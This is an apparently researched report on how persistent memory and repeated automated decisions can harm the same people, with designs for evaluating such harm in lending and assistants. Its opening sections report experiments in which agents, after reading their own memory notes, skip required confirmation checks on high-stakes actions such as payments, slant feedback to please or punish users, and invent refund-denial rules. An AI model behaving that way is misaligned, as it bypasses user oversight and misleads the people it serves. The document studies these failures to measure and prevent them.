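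In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues had a simulated user tell an agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor chore, such as deleting an old file. The agent then wrote its own note, which the researchers loaded into a new session with a high-stakes task, such as changing a payment. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in under 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

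A model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction. But more faithful notes wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the agents still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs when they received the original conversation instead of a note.

Liang and colleagues also tested how memory affects judgments of a user's own work. Some simulated users complained that they had suffered a setback, such as a failed exam, after receiving feedback that missed their errors. With notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect, and Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%. A student who once complained about lenient marking could therefore repeatedly get unfair criticism on later essays.

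### When luck becomes a lesson

Some agents write lessons from their successes and failures, so a chance failure can become a lasting judgment. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) created 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools, one of which had a clearly better record over hundreds of runs. In a scripted run, an agent used the better tool, which failed by chance. Each of 11 models wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then saw both tools' full records, learned that the last run had failed, and chose a tool for the next one.

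With the lesson in memory, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note. The models already knew about the failure in both cases, so the lesson added no new observation. Most of the effect came from tasks whose records didn't show whether failures were independent. In those tasks the effect was 18 percentage points, but switching tools was not clearly a mistake, since a recent failure could indicate a continuing fault. Where the records ruled out a continuing fault, the effect was 4 points.

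The rates behind the average varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on the next choice.

The experiment doesn't show whether agents would draw the same kind of lesson about people. If they did, two identical customers could get different treatment for years because one customer's first payment failed during a bank outage. That would resemble Laufer's model of risk assessment, in which early luck leads to different outcomes for identical parolees.

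### Remembering without acting

Memory can also fail someone by having no effect. Feng, Ma and Chersoni tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and needs of invented users. For each one, a Know test asked directly whether the system remembered it, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" An Act test then gave the system a task where the fact should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. Their main measure is

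utilisation rate = (facts recalled and acted on) / (facts recalled)

GPT-4o-mini had a utilisation rate of only 16% when given the full history. Adding Mem0 raised this to 55%, and the best system acted on about two-thirds of what it recalled. Health needs had the lowest rate, followed by therapy-related and emotional needs. Recall depended on how the user had mentioned the fact. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99% of facts that users stated outright but only 49% of those they mentioned in passing, for example in an email they wanted polished.

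Each need had only one Act test, so the results don't show whether a system that overlooks an allergy once will overlook it every time. If it does, the failures fall repeatedly on the same user.

Models also use memories that don't apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. When a stored preference was irrelevant to a request, people recognised this 86% of the time, compared with 6% to 38% for the four models tested. A developer therefore can't fix both problems just by making a model rely more, or less, on everything it remembers.

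### Hiring, credit and customer service

Experiments in which an agent meets the same applicant, borrower or customer again are hard to find. In the hiring studies, the agent mostly stores the recruiter's history instead of the applicant's. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, simulated 1,000 recruiters with an agent based on GPT-4.1. In one test, the agent received ten men and ten women for each job and reordered them to suit the recruiter's past choices. The researchers estimated men's share of readers' attention from the candidates' positions. It rose from 53% to 58% for recruiters who had chosen men before and fell from 52% to 40% for those who had chosen women.

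Gharat and colleagues also report that personalisation made the shortlists more useful. They measured usefulness by how closely the top candidates resembled people the recruiter had already shortlisted, so an agent that reproduced a recruiter's past bias could score well. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) also evaluates a hiring assistant from the recruiter's side, over 15 simulated days. It measures, for example, how well the assistant learns which requirements are flexible, but not what happens to applicants.

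*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which simulated users sent an agent 100 messages, some with prejudiced remarks, such as blaming a setback on members of a particular group. At intervals, the researchers asked the agent to score, on measures such as likely salary or creditworthiness, people who differed only in their group. They calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average scores on a 100-point scale.

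When 30% of messages contained such remarks, this figure rose by 5.65 points over 80 messages for DeepSeek-V3.1 with Mem0. For two groups that started out equal, that would be a gap of about 11 points. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed little. The experiment shows that one user's prejudice can affect how an agent scores other people, but it doesn't follow any of those people from one decision to the next.

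A customer-service scenario in *MemEvoBench* (2026) comes closest to the case of an agent dealing with the same customer repeatedly. The agent remembers a forum post claiming that people who return many orders are trying to get free items. It turns this into a rule that automatically declines certain refund requests from accounts with a return rate above 15%. Such a rule would repeatedly decline requests from the same customers, including those whose orders arrived broken. The scenario illustrates a risk but doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

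### From a changed reply to a harmed person

These experiments show that memory can change what a model writes or does, but they don't show harm to anyone, because the users, applicants and customers were all invented. For a false note to harm Dana, the system has to retrieve it, the model has to follow it, and Dana or someone else has to act on the result. She might ignore the list of expensive lenders because she knows a better lender. Tool calls need fewer steps to cause harm, because agents usually carry them out without the user checking each setting.

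As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of users have a false note in the assistant's memory, the assistant uses the note in half of their requests, and one in five of those replies leads to a bad decision. Across all users, 0.5% of requests would lead to a bad decision, but users with a false note would average two bad decisions in every 20 requests. A study of real users would need to measure these rates.

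The five-day trial of relationship advice did involve real people, but it didn't test what happens when the stored information is wrong.

### What remedies can do

Turning memory off would prevent these errors but lose its benefits. Dana would have to explain her circumstances every evening, and someone with an allergy would have to mention it every time. Memory can also reduce unnecessary interruptions. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), agents that kept notes in files matched users' preferences about how to interact 59% of the time, compared with 50% for agents without memory. Other kinds of memory brought no clear gain.

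One remedy is to limit where an agent may use a memory. When Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, the share of critical settings that changed for the worse fell from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every irrelevant memory from their benchmark, but on 50 harder cases it let through 10% of the irrelevant memories and kept only 61% of the relevant ones, so it could easily discard a health need. In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026) used fixed rules to decide which memories reach the model and how to label them. Their two methods reduced failures by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points, but Liu and Ding say that preserving the useful effects of memory remains unresolved.

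Developers can also change how agents write notes. Nakayashiki asked models to judge a decision by what the agent knew beforehand, which lowered the rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same writing instruction after success and failure, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1%.

Ma and colleagues had a second model label biased memories, so that the agent could separate a user's opinion from fact. Without labels, DeepSeek-V3.1's bias score rose by 5.65 points. It rose by 2.55 points when a capable model did the labelling, and by 6.25 when a small model did. *HabitusMem* cautions that marking a memory's status doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect it.

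Retraining can make a model less sensitive to profiles. In *The Personalization Trap*, Gemma 2 2B initially gave privileged users an advantage of 5.5 points. After training on 500 examples, it slightly favoured disadvantaged users, by 2.3 points, but it also became about four points worse at following instructions.

Expiry would limit how long a mistake lasts, much as bankruptcies eventually drop off American credit files. A four-month limit would have removed Dana's false note before September, but only after it had affected the car loan and the landlord's letter. The same limit would delete a note about a permanent allergy, so different kinds of memory need different limits. An expired note should probably be deleted rather than marked as out of date, because *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes old memories that still influenced answers after the agent had recognised newer ones.

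Letting users inspect an assistant's notes about them works best for catching factual errors. Dana would spot a false claim that she had missed three payments. But she might approve a note saying that she dislikes being asked for confirmation, because it sounds true, without realising that an agent could apply it to a large payment. Liang and colleagues found that how broadly a note was worded didn't reliably predict how often agents acted unsafely, so even a careful reader can't tell from the text which notes are dangerous. An assistant could instead show which notes it used for each reply. Dana might then have caught the mistake in April. If she found it only in September, she could delete the note, but the landlord would still have her letter.

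## How to build an evaluation that follows people over time

Experiments with invented users can show how a false note in an assistant's memory leads to a bad letter. An evaluator has to follow real users to find out how often this happens and what harm it does. Before collecting data, the evaluator needs to decide which records belong to the same person, when to start and stop counting, what counts as harm, and what to compare it with.

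### Linking one person's records

Errors in linking records can hide repeated harm or make it appear where there was none. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses Dana six times, and she changes her surname after the third refusal. If the evaluator's software treats the two names as two applicants, each has three wrongful refusals, and a count of people with five or more misses her. If the software merges two applicants who share a name and date of birth, and each has three wrongful refusals, the count wrongly includes one person with six.

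Mistakes in matching records to people are probably more common among the people a system misjudges. A claimant whose records match too poorly to pass an agency's identity check will also be hard for an evaluator to match. The evaluator should therefore check a random sample of matches by hand and calculate the results under both a strict matching rule and a loose one. If 2% of people have five or more wrongful refusals under the strict rule and 6% under the loose one, the matching needs more work before anyone relies on either figure.

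An evaluation of an assistant may miscount people if it tracks them by account, because a family may share one account and one person may have two. It also needs a rule for duplicate submissions. If a website crashes and Dana sends the same form three times, that should count as one decision.

### Choices to fix in advance

The evaluation should follow each person from the first decision about them, because starting with current applicants misses everyone who has already given up applying. It also has to continue long enough for the harm to appear. A missed rent payment may take a few weeks to show up, and an eviction may take a year or more.

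The definition of an adverse outcome should be specific enough that two reviewers would usually agree on whether a case qualifies. A lender might define it as "a refusal of someone who met our repayment standard when they first applied". The definition refers to the first application because refusals can make people less creditworthy.

Writing down the metric, time window and baseline beforehand stops people from picking the results they like. With five metrics, four windows and three baselines, an evaluator can calculate 60 results. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and all were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%. Real results overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still far above 5%. A company that wanted to look harmless could search the same 60 results for a reassuring one.

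The plan also has to cover people who leave. Suppose 1,000 people start claiming a benefit, and a year later 150 have stopped. Of the 850 who remain, 85 (10%) are behind on their rent. The figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 8.5%, if none of the leavers is behind, to 23.5%, if all of them are. If the evaluator picks 50 leavers at random, reaches all of them and finds 20 behind, the estimate for the whole group becomes 14.5%. Fifty replies to a mass email would be much weaker evidence, since the people in most trouble may be the least likely to answer.

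### Five person-level metrics

Let e_it be 1 if decision t wrongly harms person i, and 0 otherwise. S_i is the sum of e_it over the window, and N is the number of people who started the evaluation.

- Share ever harmed: (number of people with S_i ≥ 1) / N
- Share harmed k or more times: (number of people with S_i ≥ k) / N
- Longest run of adverse decisions: L_i, the largest number of consecutive decisions for which e_it = 1
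- Time to recovery: R_i = (date when person i's outcome is back at its baseline) − (date of the harm)
- Growth of the group gap per round: (G_T − G_1) / (T − 1), where G_t is the gap between two groups' average outcomes in round t, and T is the last round

Here are five invented claimants, each with eight monthly decisions. An X marks a wrongful denial.

| Claimant | Decisions | Total | Longest run |
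|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – – – – – – – – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | – X – – – X – – | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | – – – – – – – – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | X X X X – X – – | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | – – – X – – – – | 1 | 1 |

The error rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%. The share ever harmed is 60%, and the share harmed three or more times is 20%. The longest run is claimant 4's four months without money, which could be far worse than five denials spread over several years.

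People who receive more decisions have more chances to reach any given number of denials, so the evaluator should compare people over the same number of decisions, such as each person's first 20. A claimant who gives up after three denials can never reach five, so the evaluator should also report how many people left, and after how many denials, alongside the denial counts.

Average time to recovery can understate harm because some people don't recover before follow-up ends. If 60 of 100 people clear their rent arrears within a year, taking four months on average, and the other 40 are still behind, the four-month average leaves out the worst cases. It is better to report the share still behind after three, six and twelve months. Using a person's earlier income as the baseline can also understate harm. Someone whose income was rising before a wrongful denial may return to the old level and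 still be worse off than similar people who weren't denied.

For the last metric, suppose the gap between two groups' average credit scores is 30 points in the first quarter and 54 in the ninth. The gap has grown by an average of 3 points a quarter. The evaluator has to use the same people throughout, because newcomers could widen the gap even if nobody's score changed. A gap that stays at 30 has zero growth, but the group with lower scores may still pay more for credit than the other group every quarter.

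### How many people to follow

When errors cluster on particular people, a large number of decisions can contain surprisingly little information. For N people with m decisions each, the equivalent number of independent decisions is

N × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the measure of clustering from the earlier examples. With 1,000 people, 20 decisions each and a ρ of 0.49, the 20,000 decisions carry about as much information on the error rate as 1,930 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored the clustering would report an error rate of 5% with a margin of 0.3 percentage points either way, when the right margin is about 1 point.

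Collecting more decisions about the same people barely helps. With 40 decisions per person, the equivalent number rises only to about 1,980. Following twice as many people instead doubles the original number, to about 3,860.

When estimating the share of people harmed five or more times, the sample size is the number of people. An evaluator needs about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares of 4% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. Small pilots are therefore bad at finding concentrated harm. If 4% of people face very high error rates, a pilot with 50 participants would include two of them on average, and would have a 13% chance of including none.

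### Holdouts and learned behaviour

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of people who keep the old version of a system while others get the new one. Keeping the holdout for months gives slow effects time to appear. Short experiments can overstate or understate the long-term effect because users are still learning. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty, where interest in a new feature fades, from primacy, where people use it more as they get used to it.

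Even a long experiment mixes the system's immediate effect on people with how it has changed them over time. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separate the two in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They wanted to know whether poor advertisements on Google's search pages teach people to ignore advertisements in general. Their studies usually showed one group different advertisements from a comparison group for about three months, then showed both groups identical pages. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from their earlier experience.

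That method produces no results until the treatment ends. To get results sooner, Hohnhold and colleagues also showed the new advertisements to a fresh random group each day. Both groups saw the new advertisements that day, but only the long-term group had been seeing them for months.

The same design could show whether an agreeable assistant changes its users. In this invented example, the outcome on day 90 is the share of users who ask the assistant about a personal dispute.

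| Group | Share asking about a dispute |
|---|---|
| Neutral assistant for 90 days | 12% |
| Neutral assistant for 89 days, agreeable on day 90 | 15% |
| Agreeable assistant for 90 days | 20% |

The agreeable assistant raises the share by 3 percentage points on the day itself, and its users' earlier experience adds another 5. A lender could adapt the method by randomly assigning applicants to two cut-offs for a year, then applying the same rule to everyone. If the people who faced the stricter cut-off get more refusals in the second year, the first year's rule must have caused the difference.

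Hohnhold and colleagues report that their research led Google to cut the amount of advertising on its mobile pages by about half over two years, whereas short experiments might have supported showing more. The researchers measured averages for whole groups, so their results can't show whether a few people changed a great deal. They also tracked people through browser cookies, which people delete. To measure effects on individuals, an evaluator needs to track people by account and keep asking them questions after they stop using the service.

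Three months is a long time when developers replace their AI models so often. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the conference paper on the same research, offers a faster alternative, a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. Developers would probably need to run many long trials of assistants before anyone could trust such a model. Hohnhold and colleagues had very few data points, since each one took a whole study, and they found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict than the effects of changes to the quality of the advertisements.

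### Testing repeatedly without extra false alarms

Detecting harm that builds up slowly requires regular checks, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing is wrong, an auditor who runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on all the data so far, after each of 20 equal batches, has about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm.

One solution is to treat the test as a bet. Suppose an agency claims that at most 5% of its decisions are wrongful denials. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and checks decisions one at a time. A wrongful denial multiplies the money by 2.9, and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.9. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks the total. If the true rate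 is 15%, the money typically reaches $20 after about 45 decisions.

The guarantee fails if the auditor bets on several decisions about the same person and errors are concentrated in a few people, because the auditor could win repeatedly on those people even if the agency's figure was correct. It is safer to bet once per person, for instance on whether they had two or more wrongful denials in their first five decisions.

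### Finding patterns in complaints

People often know that something has gone wrong before an auditor does. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) turns their complaints into a running test. The test compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone who uses the system, and raises an alarm when the first share is clearly more than β times the second, where β is chosen by the tester.

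A group may also report harm more readily than others. If its members file at most b times as many reports per harm as the average, their risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. For example, if a group makes up 10% of applicants and 21% of reports, and b is at most 1.5, its members suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. Evaluators can't work out b from the reports alone, so they have to estimate or assume it.

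Dai and colleagues first applied the test to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They put the reports in order of arrival and tracked 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β set at 2, the betting version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, while someone monitoring the reports as they arrived would have had to learn this from doctors' case reports.

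The second test used 183,000 mortgage applicants whom three large American lenders turned down in 2019. The researchers counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated complaints for 115 groups under three assumptions about who complains.

| Who is most likely to complain | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True risk in flagged group | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True risk in flagged group |
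|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with low debts | 638 | 1.70 times average | 16,425 | 1.98 times average |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 times average | 9,977 | 1.89 times average |
| Applicants with high debts | 403 | 1.65 times average | 4,629 | 1.76 times average |

The test usually found groups with a high rate of harm even when many complaints came from people whose refusals didn't count as harmful. With a higher β, it found worse-affected groups but needed many more reports. The results don't prove discrimination, because a lender can have other good reasons to refuse someone with low debts.

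The test is designed to compare groups, not to count repeated harm to individuals. But a group can be any set of people whose share of users is known, so an agency could define one as "claimants with at least two earlier denials". If this group made up 5% of claimants but filed 20% of the reports of wrongful denial, the agency would have a reason to check whether wrongful denials were concentrated in it. The agency would still need to find out whether earlier denials change how often people complain, since some may have learned how to complain and others may have given up. It should also count each person once, since Dai and colleagues assume that reports are independent.

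*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that correcting incidents one by one does limited good, and that reporting systems that don't combine their reports seem to have had little wider effect. That seems right for a fault that affects many people once. But when errors are concentrated on the same people, correcting one person's file can prevent many later errors, so a good complaints system should both correct individual files and combine reports.

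### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person. It can hold a hundred sessions with an assistant in an afternoon without risk to anyone. A researcher can also rerun the same simulated life with one false note removed. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues list simulation as one of three ways to study long-term use, along with randomised trials and field studies.

Evaluators have good reason to doubt what simulated users report about themselves. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues point out that psychological scales are designed for people, whereas a model's output only superficially resembles human behaviour. A simulated user's high score on a loneliness scale is therefore not evidence that a real user would become lonely.

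A more direct check is to simulate a trial that real people have already completed. For example, when simulated users talk to the warm and cold assistants for a month, the warm assistants' advantage should shrink, as it did with real people. The model must not have been exposed to the published results, and a match would support using it only for similar questions.

Simulation is more reliable for questions about the software, such as whether an assistant still retrieves a false note in session 30. Where human behaviour matters, researchers can vary their assumptions about it, as Dai and colleagues did with complaints. Between the most and least favourable assumptions, the number of reports before the first alarm differed by a factor of about 1.6 at the lower β and about 3.5 at the higher β. A range like this shows how much the result depends on assumptions about people, but it can't establish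 which assumptions are right.

### Following people without profiling them

To count how often AI systems have failed the same person, an evaluator has to put all of that person's refusals in one file. A lender that saw six refusals from others in that file might refuse the person too, and the evaluation would then have created the feedback loop it was meant to detect.

The most important safeguard is to keep the file that links people's records away from anyone who makes decisions about them. Replacing names with codes helps but doesn't make the file anonymous, because anyone who knows the dates of a few of an applicant's applications could probably pick out that person's record. Evaluators can store months instead of exact dates, delete individual records once they have calculated the metrics, and publish no figure that describes only a handful of people. Cryptographic methods also let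 several lenders count the applicants they all refused without showing each other their lists. Following a few thousand volunteers is less intrusive than linking everybody's records, but volunteers may differ from the people who most need protection.

Evaluators who compare groups can't check for ethnic bias without some information about ethnicity. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses this conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law in the EU. In July 2026, the EU amended its AI Act to let more organisations use sensitive data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) explains that biases can come from the organisations that use a system as well as from its developer.

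The new provision, Article 4a, allows this only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It requires pseudonymisation and strict controls on access. Organisations can't give other parties access to the sensitive data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. These protections are sensible, but they make some cumulative harms harder to measure. Several lenders couldn't simply pool data on ethnicity to see whether they all refuse the same minority applicants. A lender that deleted the data after fixing one bias might also be unable to check whether the gap closed over the next three years.

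### What current law requires

Article 4a mentions the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, which is a feedback loop. But it only permits organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other systems, to look for bias, and expressly creates no duty for them to do so.

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, a developer must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the developer must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could be a basis for studying shared errors. The duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by police forces. The article doesn't require developers to count repeated harm to one person.

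Under *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the monitoring duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the requirements that monitoring has to check, start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect before those dates. One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

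The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Without any change to the law, it could ask developers to report how many people received several adverse decisions.

New York City already requires hiring-tool audits that compare groups' selection rates. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires an audit within a year of a tool's use. According to the National Law Review, employers must also publish the number of applicants in each category and the number whose category is unknown. An employer can meet these requirements without finding out whether the same applicants fail year after year.

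### A design for a lending model

This plan is for a lender that is about to replace its approval rule and wants to know whether the new rule would repeatedly reject the same creditworthy people.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| People | 25,000 people who apply for the first time, including those the lender refuses |
| Window | Three years from each person's first application |
| Adverse outcome | Refusal of someone who met the repayment standard when they first applied |
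| Baseline | A random tenth of applicants, who stay under the old rule for all three years |
| Main metric | Share of people wrongly refused three or more times |
| Other metrics | Longest run of wrongful refusals; months until the person gets affordable credit from any lender; quarterly growth in the gap between groups' credit scores |
| People who leave | Credit files for everyone who agrees, and interviews with a random 200 who never reapplied |
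| Monitoring | A betting test every quarter, with one bet per person |
| Privacy | Coded records that lending staff and software can't see |

Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so staff should re-examine every refusal of the 2,500 people under the old rule and of 2,500 randomly chosen people under the new one. They should use fresh information and not see the software's decision. With 2,500 people in each group, the lender has a good chance of detecting a difference if the main metric is 1% in one group and 2% in the other. Calculating the old rule's decisions for everyone without acting on them would be cheaper, but it wouldn't show how people's later applications would have gone under that rule.

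A lender can use a lottery to test whether a refusal causes later ones. It approves a random half of about 3,100 applicants just below the new cut-off, then compares how often other lenders refuse each half. This sample is large enough to detect a difference between refusal rates of 40% and 45%. The lender should also track defaults, since some of the extra loans will hurt the people who get them.

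The lender should write into the plan beforehand what it will do if the result is bad. For example, if the share of people wrongly refused three or more times is clearly above 1%, the lender could have a person decide every application from anyone already refused twice.

### A design for an assistant

This plan is for a developer that wants to know whether persistent memory helps or harms the people who use it.

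| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| People | 5,000 new adult users who agree to take part |
| Comparison | Memory on for a random half, off for the rest |
| Window | Six months of use, with a last questionnaire three months later |
| Adverse outcome | A fall of one point or more, on a seven-point scale, in satisfaction with other people |
| Main metric | Share of people with that fall after five months, compared between the two halves |
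| Other metrics | Share of people who received three or more replies based on a false note; longest run of such replies; time until someone corrected the note |
| People who leave | Questionnaires and payment continue whether or not they still use the assistant |
| Monitoring | A monthly betting test for serious harm, such as losing money by following bad advice |
| Privacy | Researchers see codes and scores, and read only conversations that users choose to share |

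Some people will report a large fall by chance or because of events in their lives, so the main metric compares the two halves. Detecting a difference between 4% and 6% takes about 1,860 people in each half. If a quarter drop out, the developer needs to start with about 2,500 in each.

Participants in the memory group review their notes once a month and mark the false ones so they can be counted. This will miss notes that are true but too broad. It will also lead to some errors being removed sooner, since people will want to delete the ones they find. The developer could have half the group review their notes monthly and the other half only at the end, to measure how much the review itself helps.

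In the sixth month, both halves use the assistant with memory off. Any remaining difference, such as in how often people ask it for personal advice, comes from the previous five months. The main questionnaire goes out before this change because losing a familiar feature could upset people. The developer will probably update the model during the trial and should give each update to both halves on the same day.
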